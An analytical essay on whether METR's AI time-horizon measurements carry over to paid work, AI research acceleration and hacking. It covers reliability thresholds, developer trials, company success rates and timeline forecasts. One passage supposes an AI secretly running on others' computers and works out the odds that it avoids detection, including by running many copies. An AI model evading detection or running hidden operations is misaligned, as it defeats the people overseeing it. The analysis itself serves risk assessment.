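METR says that tasks may need a success rate of 98% or more when reliability is critical and success is hard to verify. A lower rate can be enough when success is easy to check, failures have minor consequences and the user can try again. Only some valuable uses of AI meet these conditions, and the same is true of harmful uses.

When nobody can check the result or try again, the cost of failure sets the required success rate. If using the AI saves an amount *s* each time and each failure costs *L*, it is worth using only when

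$$p > 1-\frac{s}{L}$$

An AI that succeeds half the time is worth using only if a failure costs no more than twice what the AI saves per attempt. If a failure costs 50 times that saving, the AI must succeed at least 98% of the time.

In a software project, tests catch many faults cheaply, a failed attempt mostly wastes computing and time, and the company can start again. The main expense is having people judge whether the result is good. Suppose a review takes 24 hours, and a person does the 167-hour project from scratch if the AI fails. With GPT-5's pattern of thirds, giving the AI one attempt cuts the average human time to about 108 hours. A second attempt cuts it to 106, but allowing five raises it to 121, because reviewers spend so long on projects the AI can't do.

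So a 50% success rate is useful here, but it saves much less than someone might expect from an AI that can do a month's work. People would save more if they could reuse parts of the failed attempts. However, METR warns that a more capable AI will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure may take people longer to sort out.

Using another AI as the reviewer would save more, but only if it judges well. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November 2026 update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reliable AI review may therefore come later for work that requires judgment than for work with a clear right answer.

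If an AI that prepares payroll saves $5 per payslip and each mistake costs $250 to fix, it has to get at least 98% of payslips right to break even. At that rate, a company with 500 employees would still pay ten of them incorrectly every month. Checking each payslip could take almost as long as preparing it, and an underpaid employee might miss a rent payment before the error is corrected.

But the company could ask the AI to write a payroll program and test it against last year's records. The company would then have one result that is fairly easy to check instead of thousands that are hard to check, so an AI that succeeds half the time might be good enough. How much reliability a job needs depends partly on how people organize it.

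An attacker searching for software flaws can test a copy of the program in private, where failures alert nobody, and can easily recognize a working attack. Irregular's tests showed that repeated attempts can be cheap enough even when fewer than 2% succeed, so a 50% success rate is far more than an attacker needs. Any serious flaw may be enough, so getting stuck on one part of the program matters little.

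Many such searches also split easily into separate pieces, so they aren't long tasks by METR's definition, and a model could be very good at them without having a long time horizon. Defenders can run the same searches, but they then have to fix what they find without breaking anything, which is harder to check.

**An operation that must stay hidden.** An AI secretly running on someone else's computers may be unable to tell whether anyone has noticed it, and being discovered once may end the operation. If it has a 98% chance of avoiding detection each day, it has a 55% chance of lasting a month but only about one chance in 1,600 of lasting a year. To have an even chance of lasting a year, it must keep its daily risk of detection below 0.2%. METR can't measure the very high success rates that such an operation requires.

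Running many operations at once could make up for low reliability. If each operation must get through five stages, with a 50% chance of success at each, then 100 independent operations have a 96% chance of at least one success. But operations run by copies of the same AI may make the same mistakes, and defenders who discover one operation can look for the same signs elsewhere, so running 100 might give little more chance of success than running one.

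## Does benchmark success carry over to paid work?

AI systems usually do worse at paid work, which isn't designed to be scored, than at benchmark tasks of the same length. How much worse depends on the kind of work and on who decides what counts as success.

Kwa and colleagues looked for this gap within their own tasks. They listed 16 features that make work messy, such as having to coordinate with others in real time, and counted how many each task had. The tasks averaged about three and had at most eight, whereas writing a good research paper would involve at least nine. AI agents did worse on messier tasks than their length alone would predict, but success rates rose at a similar pace on messy and clean tasks. This suggests that messiness delays AI progress without stopping it, at least up to the level in METR's tasks, which is well short of a typical research project.

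Paid work also differs from METR's tasks because employers mostly pay people who already know the job, whereas METR times newcomers. Newcomers took five to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix the same problems in METR's own code. At those ratios, a task that is a month long by METR's measure would take an insider only nine to 33 hours. The ratio is probably smaller for tasks this long, because a newcomer would learn the code during the first week or two.

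The gap is much wider when an AI has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. In its January note, METR estimated that horizons for such tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because the models were poor at perceiving what was on the screen. Horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software. If the ratio still held in November 2026, a model with a 40-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of 24 minutes to an hour on visual computer tasks. Even if both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, computer use would be 19 to 24 months behind software. This matters for the economy because people do a lot of office work by looking at a screen and clicking, though newer models may have narrowed the gap.

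### Code that works but that nobody would accept

An automatic test can check whether code works, but a company also needs code that its staff can read and change later. METR (2025) gave 18 real issues from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to resolve each one. The agent's code passed the tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its attempts and found none that a project could use without changes. Each had at least three of five kinds of fault, such as missing documentation or too few tests. The four that passed the tests would still have taken a person about 26 minutes each to repair.

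That was a small study of one model, and the judges hadn't worked on the projects. METR (2026) reported a better one in March. It paid four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes to their own projects, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real software problems.

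Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. After adjusting for that, METR found that they would reject about half of the AI changes that had passed the benchmark's tests.

These were small jobs, for which the human solutions changed about 17 lines on average. The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, as a human developer normally could. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The gap between test scores and maintainers' decisions seemed to grow by about ten percentage points a year, but when METR counted only the leading models, the growth was much smaller and could have been chance.

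Tests can also reject solutions that work, because developers often write them to check one particular change, as OpenAI points out. This hardly affected METR's study. Maintainers looked again at AI code that had failed the tests on 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

A stricter standard can shorten a horizon by more than half. On METR's curve, if reviewers accept three-quarters of the work that passes the tests, a 40-hour horizon falls to about 18 hours. If they accept only half, the AI's success rate can't exceed 50% even on the shortest tasks, so it has no 50% horizon.

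### Do developers finish sooner with AI?

A randomized trial can avoid scoring the AI's work by measuring how long people take. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each task. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

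The slowdown surprised METR because many of the tasks took about an hour, roughly the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's study of the 18 issues from the same trial may partly explain it. Code that works but needs another half hour of repairs saves much less time than its test score would indicate.

The result is now out of date, and the follow-up shows that replacing it has become hard. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

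| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR doesn't trust the later figures because developers' growing reluctance to work without AI undermined the trial. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half of their work without it. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks that METR required to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from joining.

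Most of these problems made the trial miss the largest time savings, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the trial measured. Selection had affected the first trial too. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they had withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to estimate how much the missing developers and tasks might matter. It estimated a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to lean high. That would be worth a lot of money across the software industry, but AI would still be far from doing most of the work. No one knows how well the assumptions fit the developers who refused to take part, and METR thinks those developers' speed-up could be much higher.

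Giving everyone the same task keeps people from holding back the tasks they most want AI for. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with either one than without AI. The task also favors AI because a script's running time is easy to measure.

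Another approach is to look at what developers produce with AI. Epoch AI studied 7,524 changes that OpenAI's public Codex repository accepted between April 2025 and June 2026. It used three AI models to estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By their estimates, on a small but growing share of the days people contributed, one person's output would have taken more than 24 hours. The project had accepted all of this code, so the result doesn't depend on automatic tests. However, the AI models' time estimates may be wrong, and Codex is an AI coding tool, so its developers are not typical.

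### Success rates inside AI companies

AI companies can see how well their agents do on tasks their staff need done. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents completed research tasks without human help.

| Estimated human time | Success without help, March 2026 | Success without help, October 2026 |
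|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The overall success rate therefore depends on which tasks staff delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the rise since March could come from better models, or from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

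Agents often succeed only with human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. An agent that needs one correction during a day's work may still save most of the day, so the rates in the table understate how useful agents are. But they are the right rates to compare with METR's horizons, because METR's agents work without human help.

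We can estimate approximate horizons from these rates with METR's curve if we let the middle of each band represent all the tasks in it. By this estimate, OpenAI's 50% horizon on its own work was about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. It doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than the 3.6 months on METR's tasks but faster than METR's old trend of seven months. But METR's horizon of about 40 hours for the best models is 18 times as long as OpenAI's 2.2 hours.

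The 80% horizon rose only slightly, from about 13 minutes to 16. We can't conclude much about tasks that short from only two bands, but the same contrast would appear if agents had become much better at hard tasks while still failing some easy ones.

### Naam's comparison

Naam's 33-fold gap is also for 80% success. He uses a model's score on ECI, an index that combines results from many benchmarks, to estimate the 80% horizon METR would find for the model. He compares this with the same model's 80% horizon in a company's data on its own work. The gap is 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

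Naam makes a second comparison with the best model available on September 1, 2026, for which the index implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. OpenAI's 12 minutes is close to the 16 minutes that METR's curve gives for October. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

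Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some parts of the company's AI research, with people still involved, but that the research as a whole had not sped up significantly.

In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections from critics. One is that ECI may be the wrong index, since it only indirectly estimates the time horizons that METR measures, and the two don't agree very well. If the best models had a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November, METR's usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons would put their 80% horizon at seven to ten hours, about a third of what ECI implied for September. If the 33-fold gap is too large by the same factor, the real gap is around tenfold.

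Another objection is that some of the tasks in the companies' data may be impossible. A researcher might ask for something that the data can't show, or forget to give the agent access to a file. METR removes tasks like these from its tests when it finds them, but they are part of ordinary work. On METR's curve, if 10% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon becomes 2.2 times shorter. If 19% are, it becomes about 33 times shorter, which is as large as Naam's entire gap. At 20%, there is no 80% horizon, because the agent can't reach 80% success on tasks of any length.

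Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the tasks is impossible. But impossible tasks have much less effect on the horizon at 50% success. Even if 19% of tasks were impossible, that horizon would shrink by less than half. Impossible tasks could therefore explain most of Naam's 33-fold gap, but they would still leave about a tenfold gap between METR's 40 hours and OpenAI's 2.2 hours.

The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam has little data on Anthropic because the company hasn't published success rates in comparable detail, and he criticizes it for making METR redact the best evidence from a report on its research. If Anthropic is far ahead, the most capable models do better at real work than OpenAI's and Google's figures suggest. But that wouldn't explain the gap Naam finds between those two companies' figures and benchmark estimates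 for the same models.

OpenAI and METR may be counting different people's time, which could matter more than any of these. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows its systems, METR would assign the same tasks much longer times. If newcomers are slower than insiders by the same ratio as METR's contractors are slower than maintainers, a task that takes an insider 2.2 hours would take a newcomer 11 to 40 hours. That could account for most or all of the gap at 50% success. The benchmark would then measure ability fairly well but still exaggerate economic value, because a company that delegates the task saves only 2.2 hours of a researcher's time.

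### Freelance projects

AI research is an unusual kind of paid work, and AI researchers know better than almost anyone how to use AI. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) covers a wider range of jobs, including architecture, video and game development. It tested AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The index is the share of projects for which human judges consider the AI's result at least as good as the professional's.

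In October 2025, the best agent did as well as a professional on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

The median project took its freelancer about 11.5 hours. If every project had taken that long, a score of 41.3% would correspond to a horizon of about eight hours on METR's curve, a fifth of the 40-hour horizon on METR's own tasks. The same calculation for October 2025, when the best models had horizons of a little over two hours on METR's tasks, gives about ten minutes. By this crude estimate, the gap shrank from about 14-fold to fivefold in a year. These freelance projects don't fit Naam's claim that real work is falling further behind benchmarks, though it may be true of research at OpenAI.

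The index compares only finished work, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI could replace 41.3% of freelancers. Freelancers also have to find clients, work out what those clients want and revise the work when the clients change their minds. A client who can't tell which two projects in five the AI did well also has to inspect all of them.

Task length also isn't always a good guide to which paid jobs AI can do. METR cites SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of freelance software tasks, in which a task's price didn't correlate with how often a model succeeded. Higher-priced tasks should roughly take more hours of work, so METR would expect models to fail at them more often. A main author of METR's 2025 paper wrote in January that he still didn't know why this hadn't happened.

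### Spending on AI and gains from it

A company that spends a billion dollars on a data center adds to economic activity even if nobody uses the computers for anything valuable. Economists therefore try to separate the effect of building AI from the effect of using it.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The gain was small relative to the investment because most of the money paid for imports, which add to other countries' output. Including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom, the gain was about 0.6%. These gains came from spending on AI and investors' hopes for it. Furman called the signs that AI was making the economy more productive "debatable and not large".

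Companies report similar results. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, and that share had stopped growing. Even a tiny effect counted. But profits can miss real gains, because competition may lead companies to pass the savings on to customers as lower prices.

AI has clearly brought large economic value in some places. Staff at OpenAI use agents heavily, and the median respondent to an OpenAI survey said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months, as The Rundown AI reports. The question was hypothetical, and the respondents work for a company that sells the agents, but few office tools would get such an answer. The freelance results suggest that AI could also bring large value to many other kinds of work, if clients find a cheap way to check the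 work they receive.

These effects do not amount to economic transformation. An increase of 0.6% is roughly what the US economy normally gains in three months, and most of it would vanish if the construction and the stock market boom stopped. However, these figures can't show what models with week-long horizons can do, because METR first reported such horizons in November, after McKinsey's survey and Furman's estimate. The economic data mostly reflect models with horizons of hours. If week-long horizons are enough to change the economy, the first sign should be faster growth in output per hour, starting in the industries that delegate the most work to AI.

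## Does it carry over to automating AI research?

AI companies delegate more work to AI than almost anyone else, and much of that work goes into building better AI. Automating this research saves money, as automating a hospital's billing does, but it also brings forward the abilities of later models, including any dangerous ones. If research goes twice as fast, an ability that was two years away arrives in one, and the people preparing safeguards lose a year. AI research therefore ties the economic half of the one-month claim to the dangerous half more closely than any other kind of work does.

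AI research is also the paid work that METR's tasks most resemble. If time horizons predict anything outside the test, they should predict this.

Faster research could still run into limits. Companies have only so much computing power for experiments, for example, and training each new model can take months. Forethought examined these two limits and concluded that both would slow progress but might not stop it from accelerating, because better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient.

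### Ten times faster

When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it set its danger level at AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI. It also counted anything else that set off a rapid "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI at an ever faster pace.

METR argued that a tenfold speed-up would require AI to do nearly all the engineering with very little oversight. At least in some areas, reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail takes a person more than a tenth of the time it would have taken to write it. If an AI instantly writes a program that would take a person 100 hours, and the person spends 15 hours checking it, the work goes 6.7 times faster. For a speed-up of more than tenfold, the person has to check it in under ten hours, which is safe only if the AI rarely makes serious mistakes. METR thought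 that models with horizons below about 20 hours were unlikely to be that reliable. A year later, the best models had twice that horizon.

This argument assumes that people keep checking carefully. A company in a hurry could rely on automatic tests, or have one AI review another's code, and accept more mistakes. But researchers also read, argue, plan and wait for experiments, so an AI that wrote perfect code instantly wouldn't make them ten times faster unless it also sped up most of those activities.

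The danger could also arise before AI research is fully automated. In a May review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company's argument for missing the possibility of a substantial speedup in AI research before then.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether this is already happening comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

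METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The published measurement behind this estimate uses Anthropic's version of ECI, the index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

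Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that some of its acceleration isn't real. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, in which case the 1.4 is a poor guide to Anthropic.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. The index can't show how much of the acceleration came from AI, because a benchmark score rises in the same way whether a good idea came from a company's AI or its staff. And since the index covers well-specified tasks, it provides little evidence about progress on work that benchmarks leave out.

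Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning about the cause. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe which conclusions depended on the removed evidence. It also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to read it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions cover METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which is what a skeptic would most want to see. He adds that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump in early 2026 instead of a faster trend. The unreleased models make the acceleration clear, but only Anthropic and its invited reviewers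 can test them.

Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of twofold, but the visit revealed details that the public record had obscured. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below twofold and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

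### From faster progress to faster researchers

METR's danger level is about how fast researchers work, while its finding at Anthropic is about how fast overall progress is. The two can differ greatly. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the pace of progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two.

AI improves through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to account for all of the acceleration, so algorithmic progress must more than double. Cotra puts the increase at 2.5 to 3 times. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and their own work is only one of two inputs to better algorithms. If labor and experiments matter equally, and the supply of computing for experiments doesn't speed up, then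 researchers' speed has to rise by the square of the increase in algorithmic progress. In symbols,

$$\text{researcher speed-up} \approx \big(A + (A-1)c\big)^2$$

where *A* is the speed-up in overall progress and *c* is how much training compute used to contribute, relative to algorithms. Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3 corresponds to values of *c* between 0.5 and 1.

The result depends on which of METR's figures is used. The table also uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. METR attributes a fifth of the acceleration to other causes, and removing that fifth from its figure leaves roughly the same number. The last row makes the same deduction from the figure for all developers.

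| Speed-up in overall progress due to AI | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Speed-up of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6 to 9 |
| 1.7 | 2.1 to 2.4 | 4 to 6 |
| 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.6 | 2 to 2.6 |

Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so researchers need ever more help just to keep up the new pace. This brings her guess to about tenfold, with a wide margin either way. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

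If Cotra is right, Anthropic's researchers had reached roughly METR's danger level by the autumn of 2026, when the best public models had horizons of about a week. Anthropic's staff also use unreleased models, whose horizons may be longer. But neither figure is reliable. METR has found it hard to get calibrated answers from surveys about AI's usefulness, and people who have just seen an agent finish a week's coding overnight may forget how long they then spent on the result.

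Anthropic's code output gives a less subjective check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and says that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) argued in July that standard economic models still imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided the code was as good and concise as before. In one such model, if coding accounts for a third of a researcher's output, eight times as much code doubles the total, because the cube root of eight is two. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

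Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research AI leads is lower than a tenfold speed-up might suggest. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If AI did that 26% instantly and didn't help with the rest, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times faster. A much larger speed-up would have to come mostly from work that people still led. That is possible, since a researcher can make all the decisions and still have agents do most of the labor. The 26% is also uncertain, because Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work.

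AI has plausibly made Anthropic's researchers at least twice as fast, and possibly close to ten times as fast. Other companies may be well behind. Google found no significant acceleration in its research as a whole, and OpenAI's agents, working alone, still failed at most research tasks that take people four to eight hours.

### Can AI judge what is worth doing?

Researchers also have to choose problems, and a poor choice can waste months of flawless engineering. AI is still weak at this. In November, METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models had designed useful.

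The same generation of agents does far better when feedback is quick. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, agents recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code. They can do this for some programs that would take a person weeks, because they can compare their version's behavior with the original's any number of times. METR found agents significantly weaker when a task called for strategic judgment.

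*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a narrower kind of judgment by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and comparing their answers with those of experienced researchers. It used only 92 pairs on which people tended to agree, because it makes little sense to mark a model wrong where experts disagree. Human researchers agreed with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, about a third of the way from chance to human performance.

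However, AI now seems better than experts at choosing experiments once someone has set the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended research tasks. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. This kept differences in the models' programming skill from being mistaken for differences in research judgment. A model that matches an expert's result with half as much computing power spent on experiments is rated twice as good.

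Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, but with only eight tasks the size of the lead is very uncertain (the interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37). Models' efficiency had been doubling about every three months, so if the trend was smooth, they matched the experts only around the middle of 2026.

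These results are consistent if judgment has several parts. In TasteVal, someone else has chosen a worthwhile problem and a way to score it, and the model gets feedback after every experiment. A model that designs an evaluation for METR has to work out what METR doesn't know and would find useful, which it can't learn by running experiments. Reinforcement learning is much better suited to tasks like those in TasteVal.

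Even the narrower skill could speed up research considerably, because it gets more out of scarce computing power. In Cotra's simple model, getting 2.3 times as much from each experiment would make algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast, with no increase in labor. People would still choose the problems, and METR's results suggest they will need to for a while.

### Rehearsing with 200-hour models

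METR has tried to work out what research would be like with AI slightly beyond the one-month level. Kwa (2026) describes a two-hour tabletop exercise in which three METR researchers, one of them a manager, played themselves. They kept their real priorities but pretended to have AI with a horizon of about 200 hours, while everyone else still had the AI of February 2026.

Kwa acted as gamemaster and decided how well the imaginary agents did. The agents succeeded half the time on easily checked tasks that would take a human 200 hours, and 80% of the time on those that would take 40 hours. They wrote as well as a new METR employee if they had the right background information. Each 15-minute turn covered half a working day, and the players got through two simulated days. They recorded what they and their agents did each hour in a shared spreadsheet.

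Most participants thought they had done one to two weeks of work in those two days, a speed-up of about three to five times over working with the AI of February 2026. Kwa warned against taking this estimate too seriously, because the players may have overestimated how much they would have finished.

Agents carried out ideas as fast as people could describe them, so what slowed the players down was reading results, checking work and deciding what to do next. On the second day, one player found that understanding what the others' agents had built took up all his time. Overnight, the agents could do perhaps 200 hours of human work, but only if someone had prepared a suitable task, such as improving a well-defined score.

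Kwa sketched a future METR project that would take about 42 days, with agents working for roughly eight hours of that time. The rest would go to running experiments, collecting data from people and waiting for others, such as an AI developer who needs two weeks to review the findings before publication. Agents would do one piece of setup in three hours that would have taken more than two weeks in 2024. If nothing else got faster, an eight-week project would then take six weeks.

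Tom Cunningham, one of the players, thought agents could ease some of these bottlenecks by predicting what a reviewer or a survey would say. A researcher could then fix the obvious problems before asking anyone. He also compared his role to that of a senior scientist who runs a laboratory and reviews other people's output all day, and he worried that junior staff would struggle to contribute.

Kwa calculated that if a horizon 17 times as long gives a threefold speed-up, speed is proportional to the horizon raised to the power 0.39. For a fivefold speed-up, the power would be 0.57. Researchers using models with a one-month horizon would then work about 2.8 to 4.5 times as fast as they did with the 12-hour models of February 2026. They would reach METR's tenfold level only if the 12-hour models had already made them 2.2 to 3.6 times as fast. Kwa estimated that the speed-up at Anthropic that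 spring was more than twofold. A one-month horizon could therefore bring researchers fairly near the tenfold level, which gives some support to METR's choice of a month, though the calculation relies on three people's guesses.

Limited later evidence fits the lower power. In METR's pilot on a fixed research task, people using Claude Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as those using Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour horizon. If Fable 5's horizon was about 40 hours, Kwa's rule predicts that they would work 1.6 times as fast. But the task had few of the delays that dominated his sketch.

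### From a time horizon to a date

The AI Futures Project has tried to forecast when AI will take over all of a company's coding, a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. A forecaster can estimate this date from time horizons by choosing a horizon long enough for the job, counting the doublings needed to reach it and estimating how long each doubling will take.

Replacing programmers takes far better than 50% reliability, so an AI's 50% horizon has to be much longer than the projects it would take on. On METR's curve, an AI that succeeds at 99% of month-long tasks has a 50% horizon of about 17 years of work. The table shows when AI would reach that horizon, or a less demanding one of a year, starting from 40 hours in November 2026 with the next doubling taking 3.6 months. These two horizons are illustrations; the AI Futures Project's model uses ranges for its settings.

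| Time for each later doubling | One-year horizon | 17-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the one before | March 2028 | October 2028 |
| The same | July 2028 | October 2029 |
| 10% more than the one before | January 2029 | Mid-2031 |

The assumption about growth moves the date by ten months for the lower level and by more than two and a half years for the higher one, because small differences compound over many doublings. When METR found that this assumption alone could move the AI Futures Project's date anywhere from 2028 to 2050, horizons were also much shorter, so errors could compound over more doublings. Earlier in 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved forward from late 2029.

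By November the group was relying mainly on other evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of reaching that point before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

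METR's report on Anthropic did most to change their minds. The most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. They then tried several methods:

- Extending the recent growth in AI's skill at choosing research gave July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027.
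- Extending staff's reports of how much faster they work gave mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of their full model that matched a 1.7-fold acceleration gave a median of February 2027.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all rely on Anthropic's data. The earliest date also depends directly on METR's estimate, and it moves later if the true acceleration is nearer the 1.4 that METR found across all developers. Extrapolating from the automation figures is risky too, because they jumped from almost nothing to 26% in six months, and the last parts of research to be automated may be the ones that need the most judgment.

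Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was somewhat more cautious in May, giving at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor with no people involved (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 455*).

The clearest dissent, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, came before METR's visit to Anthropic. It put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%, but also predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. These forecasts can both be right if such tasks don't resemble the whole of research. In that case, AI could go far beyond the one-month level on checkable software while people were still deciding what to study.

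## Does task length predict hacking ability?

The link between task length and dangerous capability is easiest to test for hacking, because evaluators can time people on attacks just as METR times them on software tasks. Several groups have calculated time horizons for hacking alone, and these have grown at roughly the same pace as METR's general horizons, usually from a lower starting point.

### Horizons for hacking tasks

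The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a set of tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on these tasks, meaning it could do tasks that take an expert 16 minutes with 80% success. GPT-5, released less than two months earlier, had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's tasks.

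In November 2025 AISI estimated that hacking horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. It also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results, for the same success rate and roughly the same period. Leaving out any one model puts AISI's own figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the two rates may not really differ.

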